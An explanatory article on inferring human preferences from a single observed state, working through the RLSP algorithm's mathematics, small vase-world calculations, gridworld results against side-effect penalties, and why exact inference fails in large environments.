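# Inferring human preferences from an observed state when the possible pasts cannot be enumerated

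## What can a single observed state reveal about what someone wants?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from evidence about them, instead of taking its goal from a formula that a programmer wrote. The evidence is usually something a person does, such as a demonstration, a rating, or a choice between two options. But people also change their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state of those surroundings is also evidence of what they want. To infer preferences from an observed state, the learner sees an environment once, after a person has been acting in it for a while, and infers what that person must have cared about for it to look as it does.

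*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the standard example. Alice has been walking around a room with a breakable vase on the floor. She asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break anything, and the shortest path runs straight over the vase. The robot has never watched Alice move, but it can see that the vase is intact. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it by now, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point, since it stands where people walk. Most likely, then, she took care to avoid it. The robot can't tell whether she likes walking on the room's carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

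Lindner and Shah (2021), in the article *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, use a house of cards. Someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate one will at once move more carefully, although most people have never been in that situation and human ancestors did not come across card houses while foraging. What the visitor does know is that cards do not stack themselves, and that nobody goes to so much trouble for something they care nothing about. (Some visitors may want to knock it down. Even they know that this would count as destruction.)

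In both rooms, the state is evidence because most ways of acting would not have led to it. Relatively few of the ways Alice could have crossed the floor leave the vase standing. Hardly any of the things a person might do with a pack of cards end in a tower, and a careless movement afterwards would have knocked it down. A layer of dust on the vase provides hardly any evidence, because dust settles under almost any behaviour.

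People seem to make such inferences easily and from an early age. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review experiments in which children look at a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and judge whether the person who left it that way was searching for something and how well she knew where it was. Adults can reconstruct a sequence of movements from a small pile of cookie crumbs. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) proposes that observers first work out what the absent person did and then what she wanted, and builds a computational model on that idea. According to the review, the model predicts people's reconstructions with quantitative accuracy, while simpler models that match surface features to answers fail. This is decent evidence about how people reason but weaker evidence that they reason correctly,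 and the same review notes that people are also prone to infer that an agent was involved when none was.

### Where the idea came from

The motive was a practical problem with reinforcement learning, which trains a program to find behaviour that earns a high numerical score, called the reward. The training takes no account of anything the reward leaves out. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served, and earns it sooner by being quick. This reward encourages the robot to hurry, but not to keep dirt and oil off the furniture or avoid the wine cabinet. Designers forget to include such preferences in a reward because they are so used to having them satisfied already.

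One earlier remedy was to penalise the robot for its impact, measured against what would have happened had it done nothing. But this also penalises changes people want. A robot sent for coffee might buy a cup rather than brew one, because brewing affects the water and the coffee maker. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that doing nothing looks safe because people have already arranged the room to their liking, so most changes make it worse. If so, a robot could try to infer what they arranged and why, and then avoid only the bad changes. It might even infer tasks. For example, a basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that somebody wants apples harvested.

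Shah developed the idea further in his Berkeley dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* (2020). He argues that a final state is particularly well suited to showing what a robot should leave alone, the part of a reward that people are most likely to forget to specify. The 2019 tests used gridworlds, toy environments of a few squares, where a program can consider every possible past. Lindner, Shah and colleagues moved to simulated robots with continuous motion in the conference paper *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). The paper's opening picture shows a simulated Cheetah balancing on its front leg, a pose that very few sequences of movements would produce.

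### The terms of the problem

A *state*, $s$, is a full description of the environment at one moment. In the vase room, it includes where Alice is standing and whether the vase is whole. An *action*, $a$, is something she can do in one time step, such as moving one square north. The *dynamics*, $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$, specify the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state and action. For example, stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase, and no action can repair it. The dynamics also cover events that nobody causes. Another of the 2019 rooms contains a toy train, which moves along its track by itself unless someone steps on it and breaks it.

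A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "from this square go north nine times in ten". If Alice follows a policy for a while, the result is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions:

$$\tau = (s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_{-1}, a_{-1}, s_0)$$

The numbering runs backward from the present. $T$ is the *horizon*, the number of time steps for which Alice is assumed to have acted, and $s_0$ is the *observed state*, the only entry the learner sees. Shah and colleagues call $s_0$ the initial state because the robot starts work there, although it is the last state for Alice.

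What Alice wants takes the form of a *reward*, a number for each state. A *feature function*, $\phi$, turns a state into a short list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s)$$

Suppose the features are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is at the purple door (1 or 0) and whether she is on a carpet (1 or 0), and her weights $\theta$ are −5, 1 and 0. Standing at the door with a broken vase behind her is worth −5 + 1 = −4. A trajectory's *feature counts* are the totals of each feature over its states, and its value is the sum of those totals multiplied by the same weights. Two trajectories with identical feature counts are therefore equally good to Alice whatever her weights, so evidence about her reward cannot show that she prefers one to the other.

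The last ingredient connects wanting to doing. Nobody acts perfectly, and a model in which Alice always took the best action would treat one clumsy step as proof of a strange desire. The usual assumption is that she is *Boltzmann-rational*: the probability that she picks an action rises exponentially with the total reward she can expect from it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the general form, for an option $c$ out of a set $\mathcal{C}$, as

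$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$ and two options of equal worth, she takes each half the time. If one is better by 1 she takes it in about 73% of cases, and if it is better by 5, in more than 99%. Psychologists and economists have long used the same rule to model human choice. Jeon and colleagues also derive it for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average: among all the ways of choosing that meet her standard, the Boltzmann rule is the one that assumes least about her otherwise.

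### Finding the reward behind one state

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The learner usually observes demonstrations, which are complete trajectories. Shah and colleagues instead give the learner only the final state of a single trajectory, and they call this problem "IRL from a single state". Given the actions available to Alice, the dynamics, the features and the final state $s_0$, the learner has to find the weights $\theta$ that best explain $s_0$.

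"Explain" has a precise meaning here. Any given $\theta$ implies a policy for Alice, and the policy together with the dynamics implies a probability for each trajectory. Many different trajectories may end in $s_0$, so the probability of the observed state is the sum over all of them:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The best weights are those that make this number largest. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a crude way to look for them, which is to simulate what Alice would do under each possible reward function and keep the functions that lead to states compatible with the real one. They call this method completely intractable. The 2019 algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), gets an exact answer in small worlds without trying every reward function.

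A toy calculation illustrates how strong the evidence can be. Suppose Alice crosses the room five times. Each time she can go straight over the vase, saving steps worth 1 unit of reward, or go round it. The calculation treats each crossing as a separate Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ and counts the breakage once. The vase ends up whole in only one possible past, the one in which she went round it all five times.

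| Alice's weight on a broken vase | Chance that she goes round it on one crossing | Chance that it is whole after five |
|---|---|---|
| +5 (she wants it broken) | 0.25% | less than one in a trillion |
| 0 (she does not care) | 27% | 0.14% |
| −5 (she wants it whole) | 98% | 91% |

After one crossing, an intact vase would favour "she wants it whole" over "she does not care" by less than four to one. After five crossings, the ratio is about 650 to one. If the vase stood in a corner where Alice never goes, every entry in the last column would be 100%, and the learner would learn nothing from seeing it intact. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how many chances Alice had to damage what she left intact.

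The table also shows that a single state can reveal the direction of a preference but little about its strength. A weight of −50 would explain the vase slightly better than −5 does, and −500 would explain it better still. Shah and colleagues therefore add a prior, an assumption made in advance about which weights are plausible. They use a Gaussian prior, which treats extreme values as unlikely.

### How this input differs from the usual ones

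A demonstration contains far more information than its last frame, and a demonstrator normally knows that someone is learning from her. With comparisons, a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The choice is easy to interpret because the alternatives are explicit, but each answer carries little information and takes someone's time. Lindner and Shah cite a figure of 750 comparisons for teaching the simulated Cheetah to run forward. An observed state requires no extra human effort, since Alice would have walked around her vase anyway.

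The observed state $s_0$ is less like a goal state than it looks. In goal-based reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a state for the program to reach, so the program can treat everything in it as intended. Nobody chose $s_0$ as an instruction. It contains the vase Alice protected, but also the dust she ignored and the train wherever it happened to be, and the learner has to work out which of these she cares about.

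Jeon and colleagues treat each of these inputs as a choice from a set of options. The set contains two trajectories for a comparison and every trajectory the person could have shown for a demonstration. For an observed state, they suggest that the options are all the states the world could have been in, and that the value of each is the average reward of the trajectories that lead to it. This average is close to the sum above but not equal to it. In the sum, one excellent trajectory adds a lot to a state's value even if the others leading there are poor, whereas in the average the poor ones lower it. The scheme helps show what an observed state has in common with other evidence, but the algorithms of 2019 and 2021 both start from the sum.

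### What the learner has to know beforehand

One state cannot do all this work alone. The learner also needs the dynamics and the features, and for different reasons.

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics cannot separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. To infer that keeping a vase intact took care but letting it get dusty took none, the learner must know that vases break underfoot and never mend, and that dust settles unaided. Knowing the dynamics also makes the apples informative, because apples do not move from tree to basket by themselves. Human observers rely on this kind of knowledge too. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people usually take order as a sign that somebody has been at work, but that this tendency disappears, or even reverses, when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. A learner cannot infer the dynamics from $s_0$,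 because a single snapshot shows nothing changing. Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knew the dynamics, and called the assumption unrealistic. Lindner and colleagues replaced this assumption with access to a simulator.

The features exclude absurd rewards. If any assignment of numbers to states could be Alice's reward, one candidate would give 1 to the exact arrangement in $s_0$, down to the position of the train, and 0 to everything else. It would explain the observation very well but be useless as a guide to what she wants. A reward built from "number of broken vases" and "standing on a carpet" cannot single out one arrangement in that way, and whatever it implies about this room also applies to others. However, somebody has to decide which aspects of a room could matter to a person. In the 2019 experiments the researchers chose the features by hand, and if they had left out broken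 vases, the robot could not have learned to walk around vases, however many intact ones it saw.

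## How is the inference computed exactly in a small world?

RLSP searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable, and in a small world it can compute each step of the search exactly. It starts from a guess at $\theta$, works out how Alice would behave under that guess, and calculates how probable her behaviour makes $s_0$. Then it moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats until the weights stop changing.

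A world with one vase and two time steps ($T = 2$) is enough to show the calculation. The vase starts whole. At each step Alice takes either a careful path or a shortcut, and the shortcut breaks the vase for good. The only feature is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, so $\theta$ is the reward Alice gets for each later state with a broken vase. The shortcut saves her no effort, so at $\theta = 0$ she has no reason to prefer either path. The robot arrives at time 0 and finds the vase whole.

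### From a reward to a policy

A Boltzmann-rational person weighs each action by the total reward she can expect from it, and that total depends on what she will do afterwards. The calculation therefore runs backward from the last state, where $V_0(s) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s)$. For every earlier time it computes

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s) + \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

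$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a), \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and carrying on as usual, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before choosing. This procedure, called soft value iteration, sets $V_t(s)$ to the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the action values, where ordinary value iteration would use the value of the best action. For two actions worth 0 and 5 the result is 5.007, just above the maximum. For two actions worth 0 each it is 0.69, more than either. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the excess as an entropy bonus. In the model, the person maximises her reward plus an extra amount for randomising between actions.

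In the vase world, Alice takes the careful path at her last choice with probability $1/(1+e^{\theta})$. At her first choice, the probability is $(1+e^{\theta})/(1+e^{\theta}+2e^{2\theta})$. With $\theta = -1$, these are 0.73 and 0.83. She is more careful early on because a vase broken at the first step lowers her reward twice.

The underlying method, maximum causal entropy IRL, differs from a simpler model when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Alice can have 0 for certain or toss a coin for +5 or −5. Both options are worth 0 on average, and soft value iteration has her pick each half the time. A simpler model would weight each complete trajectory by its physical probability times the exponential of its reward. It would have her toss the coin about 99% of the time, because the +5 outcome dominates the sum, as if she could choose how the coin lands. Gleave and Toyer trace this fault to measuring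 randomness over whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the world. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in her actions, given what she knows when she acts.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that in a deterministic world, where every transition has probability 0 or 1, the causal model is also an energy-based model over all possible trajectories. Each trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The vase world is deterministic, so its sum fits in a small table.

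### From a policy to the probability of the observed state

In general, the probability of a complete trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of Alice's action and the probability of what followed:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{k=1}^{T} \pi_{-k}(a_{-k} \mid s_{-k})\, \mathcal{T}(s_{1-k} \mid s_{-k}, a_{-k})$$

Here $k$ counts the steps back from the observed state. Summing over every past that ends in $s_0$ gives the probability of $s_0$. The vase world has four possible pasts:

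| Alice's two choices | States with a broken vase | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| careful, careful | 0 | $1$ |
| careful, shortcut | 1 | $e^{\theta}$ |
| shortcut, careful | 2 | $e^{2\theta}$ |
| shortcut, shortcut | 2 | $e^{2\theta}$ |

Only one of them leaves the vase whole. Its share of the total weight is

$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta} + 2e^{2\theta}}$$

Multiplying the two careful probabilities from the policy gives the same answer. With a single step, the formula would be $1/(1+e^{\theta})$.

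| Weight $\theta$ | Chance the vase is whole after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (she wants it whole) | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0 (she does not care) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +1 (she wants it broken) | 0.27 | 0.054 |

The chance that the vase is still whole falls with time for every weight, but it falls fastest for an Alice who wants the vase broken. After one step, a whole vase favours a weight of −1 over +1 by 2.7 to one, and after two steps by about eleven to one. An indifferent Alice would leave the vase whole after ten steps less than 0.1% of the time, whereas an Alice with weight −1 would do so 43% of the time.

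### Which way to move the weights

It is easy to plot $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ and find its maximum when there is only one weight. For a dozen weights, RLSP instead uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights using the slope of $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ with respect to each one.

For one complete trajectory the slope is fairly simple. The starting state and the dynamics do not depend on $\theta$, so only Alice's choices contribute. The slope of $V_t(s)$ turns out to be $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$, the feature counts she can expect from state $s$ onward, including $s$ itself. This makes sense, because raising the reward for a feature raises the value of a state in proportion to how much of that feature lies ahead. The slope for a single choice is then

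$$g_t(s,a) = \phi(s) + \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s') - \mathcal{F}_t(s)$$

The term $g$ is the feature count Alice can expect after choosing $a$, minus the count she could expect before choosing. Taking the shortcut raises the number of broken-vase states she can expect, so $g$ is positive and the choice counts as evidence for a higher $\theta$. The slope for the whole trajectory is the sum of $g$ over her choices. In a deterministic world, most terms cancel in pairs, leaving the feature counts that occurred minus those expected under the current policy from the same start.

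When chance affects which state follows an action, the full formula also corrects for luck. If Alice acts and an unlikely state follows, the plain difference would count this as evidence that she wanted that state, although she could not have known it would occur. With many demonstrations, the luck averages out. Shah and colleagues could not rely on that average, and the approximation in earlier work was not good enough for their purpose, so they derived the exact slope for a single trajectory.

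The learner does not have a trajectory, however, only its last state. The slope for the state is an average over the pasts that could have produced it:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The formula follows from the rule that the slope of any probability is that probability times the slope of its logarithm. Applying the rule to each trajectory and dividing by $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ turns $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ into $p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)$, the probability of that past given what the robot sees. In effect, RLSP performs ordinary IRL on every past at once, weighting each by this probability. The weights depend on the current guess at $\theta$, so they change after every update.

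At $\theta = 0$ all four pasts in the vase world are equally probable, and the expected number of broken-vase states is $(0 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.25$. The only past consistent with a whole vase has no broken-vase states, so the slope is $0 - 1.25 = -1.25$, and RLSP lowers the reward for broken vases. If the robot had found the vase broken, three pasts would have been consistent, with an average count of 1.67, and the slope would have been only +0.42. Random behaviour breaks the vase three times in four, so finding it broken is weaker evidence than finding it whole.

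### Adding up the pasts without listing them

Over a longer history, there are too many possible pasts to list. Dynamic programming doesn't need to list them, because two pasts that reach the same state at the same time have the same chances of reaching any later state. The algorithm can therefore add their probabilities and carry only the total forward. Shah compares this to value iteration. The algorithm still needs an entry for every state at every time step, which limits it to small worlds.

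One quantity runs backward from the end, starting with $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = \phi(s)$:

$$\mathcal{F}_t(s) = \phi(s) + \sum_{a,s'} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')$$

It stores the feature counts still to come. Two others run forward from the starting state:

$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big[\,p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)\,\big]$$

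$p_t(s)$ is the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$. It starts as the learner's belief about her starting state. $G$ starts at zero and stores, for each state, the sum of the slopes of all the partial pasts leading there, each weighted by its probability. This sum is also the rate at which $p_t(s)$ changes with $\theta$. At the end, RLSP computes the slope as $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$.

For the vase world at $\theta = 0$, the three quantities are:

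| Time | Vase | $p$ | $\mathcal{F}$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | whole | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| −1 | whole | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| −1 | broken | 0.5 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 0 | whole | 0.25 | 0 | −0.3125 |
| 0 | broken | 0.75 | 1 | 0.3125 |

Dividing −0.3125 by 0.25 gives −1.25 again, and dividing 0.3125 by 0.75 gives the 0.42 for a broken vase. The entries of $G$ at each time sum to zero, since any probability one state loses goes to another.

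### Why the answer needs a prior

Gleave and Toyer describe ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL as finding a policy whose expected feature counts match the demonstrator's. For RLSP, the slope reaches zero when the counts in the pasts that fit $s_0$ match the counts the policy produces going forward. In the vase world they never match. The only past that fits $s_0$ has no broken-vase states, but a Boltzmann-rational Alice always has some chance of breaking the vase, so her expected count is above zero. The slope therefore stays negative however low $\theta$ goes, so the maximum-likelihood weight is minus infinity.

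The Gaussian prior stops this. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it adds $-\theta$ to the slope, which pulls the weight toward zero more strongly the further it is from zero. If RLSP starts at zero and moves by half the slope at each update, the weight goes to −0.625, then −0.71, then −0.72, and settles at about −0.73. With only one step of history, it would settle at −0.40. Even with the longer history, the size of the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

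A single best weight also doesn't show how uncertain the learner should be. In the same example, the full distribution over $\theta$ gives about a 17% chance that the weight is above zero, which would mean that Alice prefers the vase broken and it survived by luck.

Shah and colleagues considered a variant that estimates this whole distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a way of drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to write down. The algorithm proposes a small random change to the weights and reruns soft value iteration, starting from the last value function. It then computes $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ times the prior. If this number has gone up, it accepts the new weights. If the number has gone down, it accepts them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new number to the old, and otherwise keeps the old weights. The weights kept at each step form the samples,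 and in their experiments the researchers used the average as the answer. Early runs were slower and noisier than the gradient method, so they did not test the variant further. They suggested using the full distribution to choose cautious policies or to ask Alice about features that remain uncertain. For example, it might be worth asking her about a vase that has a one-in-six chance of being unwanted.

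### What the algorithm inferred in five rooms

For the main tests, Shah and colleagues built gridworlds in which the robot is given a specified reward that omits part of the true reward. Each gridworld also has a starting state for Alice and a state $s_0$ that the robot sees. The inferred reward tends to favour $s_0$ over all other states, so a robot that followed it alone would mostly stand still. The researchers therefore added the inferred reward to the specified reward and measured how much true reward the resulting behaviour earned.

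They compared RLSP with a robot that follows its instructions literally and with two kinds of penalty. One charges the robot for any difference between the features it observes now and those of $s_0$. The other is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define as the average loss in how easily the agent can reach every other state, compared with some baseline state $s'_t$:

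$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. In the version that Shah and colleagues used, $R$ only indicates whether the agent can reach $y$ from $x$, and the baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. This rule heavily penalizes breaking a vase because the agent can then no longer reach any state with a whole vase.

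| Room | Literal instructions | Penalty for deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instructions | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
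| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

These RLSP results assume that the algorithm knows exactly where Alice started and what state the room was in.

In the vase room, the specified reward gives 1 for being at the purple door, and the true reward also subtracts 1 for a broken vase. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and its agent walked around the vase. It also inferred a small positive weight on carpets, because the routes from Alice's known starting point to the top door usually cross them. This weight comes only from overfitting to the few remaining pasts.

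The toy train example distinguishes changes that Alice caused from changes that would have happened anyway. The train moves at every step, and the features include every position it can occupy. RLSP gave these positions no weight because none of them helps explain $s_0$, but it inferred that Alice dislikes broken trains. The robot that penalised deviation broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Relative reachability avoided this mistake because a broken train cannot be repaired.

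In the apple room, the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot must infer its task. Alice started with an empty basket, and the basket holds two apples in $s_0$. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples left on the trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The last two weights are by-products of how apples get into the basket, but the robot still harvested apples. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, because a penalty can only discourage actions.

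The battery room tests whether an algorithm can infer that some irreversible changes are welcome. The train stops after ten steps unless it gets a fresh battery, and nobody restocks the batteries. The room started with two, and in $s_0$ one is left and the train is still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run, and its robot stayed at the purple door except to deliver the remaining battery, even when its instructions mentioned only the door. Both penalties treated using a battery as damage.

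RLSP also gave batteries a negative weight. A wish for a running train looks almost the same as a wish to be rid of batteries from $s_0$ alone. Both wishes lead to the same behaviour here, but they might not in a room without a train, where a robot with these weights would have some reason to throw batteries away.

Krakovna and colleagues also criticize comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had never acted. A robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had not acted. They recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone. This removes the incentive to undo good work, but relative reachability would probably still have failed in the battery room, because using up a battery makes some states permanently unreachable.

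The comparison slightly favors RLSP, because the researchers designed the rooms to display its properties and gave it features and a starting state that relative reachability does not need. The comparison still shows that one snapshot can support kinds of inference that neither penalty makes.

### The far-away vase, and not knowing where Alice began

In the last room, the vase is far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. RLSP inferred a weight close to zero for the vase, and its robot walked through it. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken the vase only by taking a long detour, which is so improbable that it hardly affects the likelihood.

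Shah and colleagues then repeated the tests without giving the algorithm Alice's starting state. In the recursion for $p$, this replaces a probability of 1 on one starting state with an equal probability on every state. The robot now avoided the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone over it, so the intact vase became evidence that she took care.

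In the ordinary vase room, the same change had the opposite effect and made the weight on broken vases less negative. The two-step world can reproduce both results. Suppose there is an even chance that Alice began somewhere from which she could not have reached the vase. The probability of finding it whole is then one half plus half the earlier figure, or 0.81 at $\theta = -1$ and 0.53 at $\theta = +1$, so the whole vase favours the lower weight by 1.5 to one. The ratio was eleven to one when she certainly had the chance to break the vase, and it would be one to one if she certainly had no chance. Being unsure where she started therefore gives weaker evidence than knowing she could reach the vase, but stronger evidence than knowing she could not.

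In the other rooms the effects were small. The spurious preference for carpets almost disappeared, because in many of the new pasts Alice never crosses one. The weight on broken trains became slightly more negative, perhaps because some of the new starting points are closer to the track. The weight on apples in the basket fell, since the basket might already have held one or two when Alice began (three or more would contradict $s_0$). In the battery room, RLSP gave a very small positive weight to the train losing charge, because in some of the new pasts Alice could have recharged it earlier but did not. The robot still harvested the apples and delivered the battery. Shah and colleagues conclude that the prior over starting states need not be chosen very carefully, at least in these gridworlds.

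"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" counts the far-away vase as a failure that uncertainty about the starting state repaired, and suggests that the wider range of pasts keeps RLSP from overfitting to the few that remain when the start is known. This seems right for the carpets but is less convincing for the vase. The robot that knew where Alice began had better information, and it correctly concluded that her behaviour didn't show how she felt about that vase. Lindner and Shah, who later ran their approximate algorithm in the same rooms, describe this one as a demonstration of what an algorithm cannot learn, and treat a weight near zero as the right answer. With the uniform prior, the robot protected the vase because it assumed Alice had passed up opportunities to break it, when in fact she never had any.

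## Why does exact inference fail in large environments, and how far does sampling help?

Exact inference fails because large environments have too many states. The number of possible pasts grows even faster, but dynamic programming already handles that growth.

### Counting pasts and counting states

Suppose Alice can move in four directions or stand still at each step. Over 20 steps, she has $5^{20}$ possible sequences of actions, about 95 trillion. Doubling the number of steps to 40 squares that number.

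Dynamic programming avoids this list, but it still has to go through the states. At worst, each time step requires one operation for every combination of a state, an action and a next state. The whole computation then takes up to

$$T \times |\mathcal{S}|^2 \times |\mathcal{A}|$$

operations, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. (The feature counts and slopes multiply this by the number of features.) A 7 × 7 grid with one vase has 98 states, because Alice can stand on any of 49 squares and the vase is either whole or broken. Twenty steps with five actions cost at most about 960,000 operations, and only 9,800 if each action has a single possible outcome. Forty steps cost twice as much, so a longer history is cheap.

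Adding a second vase doubles the number of states and quadruples the worst-case number of operations. Thirty objects with two positions each have $2^{30}$ arrangements, about a billion. With Alice's 49 positions included, one pass takes about five trillion operations even if the world is deterministic. An ordinary kitchen has more than thirty things that can be open or shut, clean or dirty. The learner usually can't treat the objects one at a time, because the route that takes Alice past the vase also determines which cupboards she can reach in time.

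A continuous environment has no finite list of states. The simulated Cheetah is a two-dimensional running robot. Its observed state consists of 17 numbers, 8 for positions and 9 for velocities, according to *Half Cheetah*, Gymnasium's documentation for the current version. An eighteenth, the horizontal position, is optional. Dividing each of the 17 into ten bins produces $10^{17}$ cells, and storing one eight-byte value per cell would take 800 petabytes. The actions are also continuous. Each consists of six torques between −1 and 1, and even three settings per torque would give 729 actions.

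Ten bins per number would also be too coarse. If a joint can swing through 90 degrees, each bin covers 9 degrees, but a joint turning at 60 degrees per second moves only 3 degrees in a 0.05-second time step. It usually stays in the same bin, and the table can only model when it leaves as random. A hundred bins per number would reduce this error but raise the number of cells to $10^{34}$.

RLSP must also repeat the computation for every new guess at $\theta$, because Alice's policy depends on $\theta$. Reweighting a stored collection of pasts would not avoid this, because the new weights are their probabilities under the new policy.

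Reinforcement learning has long had ways to approximate a policy without a table of states, but the average over pasts is harder to replace. Lindner and Shah call this average intractable in general.

### Guessing forward

The learner can sample possible pasts instead of enumerating them. In rejection sampling, it picks a starting state, simulates Alice under the current $\theta$, and keeps the run only if she ends in $s_0$. The fraction of runs it keeps estimates $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, and those runs are fair samples of the pasts that end in $s_0$.

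The number of runs needed depends on the true probability $p$ of $s_0$. An estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about $100(1-p)/p$ runs. In the two-step vase world with $\theta = 0$, the vase survives one time in four, so 300 runs are enough. Suppose the room also has 29 light switches, each equally likely to be up or down at the end whatever Alice wants. With $\theta = -1$, the vase survives 61% of the time, but a simulated run matches the whole room only once in about 880 million tries, so the same accuracy would take 88 billion runs. So many are needed because a run must match every switch, even though the switches give no information about what Alice wants.

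A small sample will probably contain no match to the observed state under any $\theta$. Every estimate is then zero, so the learner cannot tell a good guess at the human's reward from a bad one. If the starting state or the actions vary continuously, the chance of an exact match is zero, so more runs cannot help.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues used forward sampling in their model of the cookie crumbs. Their rooms were 7 × 7 grids with three possible goals and up to three doors, and a simulated path counted only if it passed through the square with the crumbs. They drew 1,000 combinations of door and goal and 1,000 paths for each, which makes a million paths, or roughly 333,000 per goal. Later work cites "over 300,000" per goal as a measure of how inefficient the method is, but they chose that number and did not report how few paths would have been enough.

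### Accepting a near miss

If exact matches are too rare, the learner can accept close ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) develops this approach for a more general problem, in which the learner sees only a summary of what a person did. In the paper's example, Alice can commute by several routes with different scenery, and the learner tries to infer which scenery she likes from the length of the trip in time alone. The observed state $s_0$ is also a summary of this kind, since it keeps only the last state of a trajectory.

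The exact likelihood sums over all plausible trajectories, which cannot be enumerated in a large environment. The first of two proposed approximations simulates a number of trajectories and averages the probability that each would produce the observed summary. If none could have produced it, the estimate is zero. The suggested fix is to add a small constant, such as one divided by the number of simulations. This adds no information, so if no simulation matches under any reward, all rewards receive the same score.

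The second approximation is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). It needs a measure of distance $\delta$ between a simulated summary and the real one, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a single observed state, the approximate likelihood is

$$\tilde{L}_\varepsilon(\theta) = P\big(\delta(s_{\text{sim}}, s_0) \le \varepsilon \mid \theta\big)$$

where $s_{\text{sim}}$ is the last state of a simulated trajectory. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the exact likelihood again.

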